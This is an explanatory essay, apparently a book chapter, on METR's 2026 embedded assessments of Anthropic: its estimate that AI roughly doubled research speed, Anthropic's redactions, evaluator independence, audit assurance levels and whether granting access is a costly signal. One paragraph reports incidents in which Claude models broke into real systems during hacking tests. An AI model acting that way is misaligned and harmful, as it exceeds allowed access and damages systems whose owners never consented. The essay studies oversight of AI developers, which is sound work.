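On 5 November, METR published two documents about Anthropic that drew on much more evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

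The first document was the review in which METR found the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR could reach the second conclusion because Anthropic had shared a private version of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

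Anthropic's public sentence was accurate as a best guess, but 1.97 is within 2% of the threshold, and nobody could measure the speed of research that precisely. The public therefore read a fairly firm "no", although Anthropic had privately written something closer to "perhaps". METR could still agree that the risk was low, because an early warning threshold is supposed to be reached before the danger arrives.

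In the second document, METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, made without the latest internal models, was about 1.7, so the internal data made a difference.

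The result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

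The pace could have increased for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It considered this share very uncertain and thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. On a simple reading, an 80% share means that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level, instead of 1.9 times.

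Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Earlier that week, Anthropic had filed a prospectus stating only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

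METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk, so readers can't follow most of the reasoning. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

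Describing redacted evidence is better than cutting it silently, because readers at least know where the gaps are, but it doesn't let them check METR's interpretation. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has to take METR's word for one of its most worrying findings. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. An assessor needs only honesty to report seeing a particular log entry, but interpreting ambiguous data also takes good judgement, which other experts can't test without the data.

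Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing information that speeds it up would make the danger worse. But the same information shows whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena the company. Legislators could then read the evidence without giving it to competitors, provided they kept it confidential.

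### The October terms and the White House accord

Anthropic had different powers over METR's publications in each case, so METR's name on a document doesn't tell a reader how free it was.

| METR publication in 2026 | What METR had access to | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | The model for ten business days, and information from Anthropic | Could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
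| Review of misalignment risk, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
| Review of research risk, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact any non-public information |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the most informative evidence |

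Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto its risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

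Losing the veto matters most, because Anthropic can no longer suppress an unwelcome review. It may still be able to redact a lot. Anthropic said it couldn't share with the public material useful to malicious actors, or commercially sensitive material such as details of computing power and training. An assessor measuring how fast a company's research is moving needs mostly the commercially sensitive material.

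Anthropic embedded evaluators to follow up on Amodei's September promise. It also linked the arrangement to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed voluntarily on 29 September. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could arguably do that by giving an evaluator ten days with a finished model, so the pledge is much weaker than what Anthropic has offered METR.

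OpenAI and Google DeepMind have worked with METR in separate projects. Both took part in the spring pilot, and OpenAI later asked METR to examine the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

### How independent an embedded assessor can be

Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and sell the use of their models. METR used them mostly for data analysis. METR also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It therefore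 depends on these companies for part of what its work requires, though none of them pays its salaries.

In September the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not meaningfully check the company. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards that apply to financial auditors, and also thought it had too few staff. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal backing, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

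METR's publications are evidence against part of this criticism. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and disputed Anthropic's public wording in November, which a captured assessor would have been unlikely to do. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. But both of METR's reviews of the research section agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR has not yet had to publish a finding that would force Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model, so we don't know whether its access would survive one.

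The prospect of a job can also influence evaluators, since those who hope to work for a developer have a reason to avoid offending it. People in this field move easily between developers and outside organizations, as two contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53 did. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed would help, though it might discourage some experts from becoming evaluators. Assessors also depend on individual employees at the developer, and OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact there this autumn.

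Even a fully independent assessor can miss what it isn't asked to examine. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web considered this the most serious thing in the report. The disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons, while METR's two reviews covered misalignment and automated research.

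A company sometimes finds a problem just by preparing for an assessor. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found in it a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Anthropic, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, but it might have missed it without the request for records.

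### Grading the strength of an audit

AVERI, the institute founded by Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale for how much an audit can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify a company's conduct, using methods that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive them. Governments might need that degree of confidence before relying on an international agreement.

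A scale like this would discourage companies from calling both ten days of tests and eleven weeks of interviews "independent". METR's November assessment went well beyond a test of one model, but it was far from the highest level. Anthropic supplied the data and controlled access to its systems, so METR could have missed something the company held back. The October arrangement should make it harder to withhold information, because evaluators who can search internal systems themselves don't depend on employees to choose what they see.

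Deeper access doesn't guarantee a better assessment. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Simula found Anthropic's system card weak on repeatability, and METR's redacted assessment has the same weakness. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat METR's analysis without making any of the evidence public.

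### Whether access is a costly signal

In the earlier example, inspections were a separating signal because they cost a committed developer 2 and an uncommitted one 8, while trust was worth 5. That result requires that inspectors can publish what they find. If an uncommitted developer can veto the report, it can hide its shortcuts and keep using them, so its cost falls to about 2. Both developers then invite inspectors, and outsiders can't use the invitation to tell them apart.

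Suppose instead that the developer can remove trade secrets but not conclusions, and that inspectors may state which findings the cuts affect. An uncommitted developer could conceal some of its shortcuts, which might reduce its loss from inspection to 6. That is still more than it would gain from being trusted, so the signal works. By this reasoning, Anthropic made its invitation much more informative when it gave up the veto, and would make it less informative if it stretched the definition of sensitive information.

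Giving assessors access has some drawbacks that are the same for every developer, so accepting them doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. For example, a developer that shares secrets with an evaluator gives thieves a second place to look for them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A careful developer might even mind this risk more than a careless one.

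The access is also not a true installment cost, because Anthropic can avoid future costs by ending it. Its public promise of continuing access ties its hands somewhat, since outsiders would probably notice if METR's team left. A cancellation fee would bind the company more firmly, and a law giving evaluators a right of entry would remove the choice. Access would then no longer work as a signal, because every developer would have to grant it. But the public would learn more from inspections of reluctant companies than from seeing which companies volunteer.

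Anthropic may also have gained from METR's findings. A report that AI is doubling the speed of Anthropic's research alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it could attract investors as the company prepares to sell shares. If that benefit is large enough, a developer not committed to safety would invite the same evaluators. Better evidence of commitment would be a finding that pleased none of Anthropic's audiences, such as a safeguard that didn't work, published in METR's words while Anthropic could still end METR's access.
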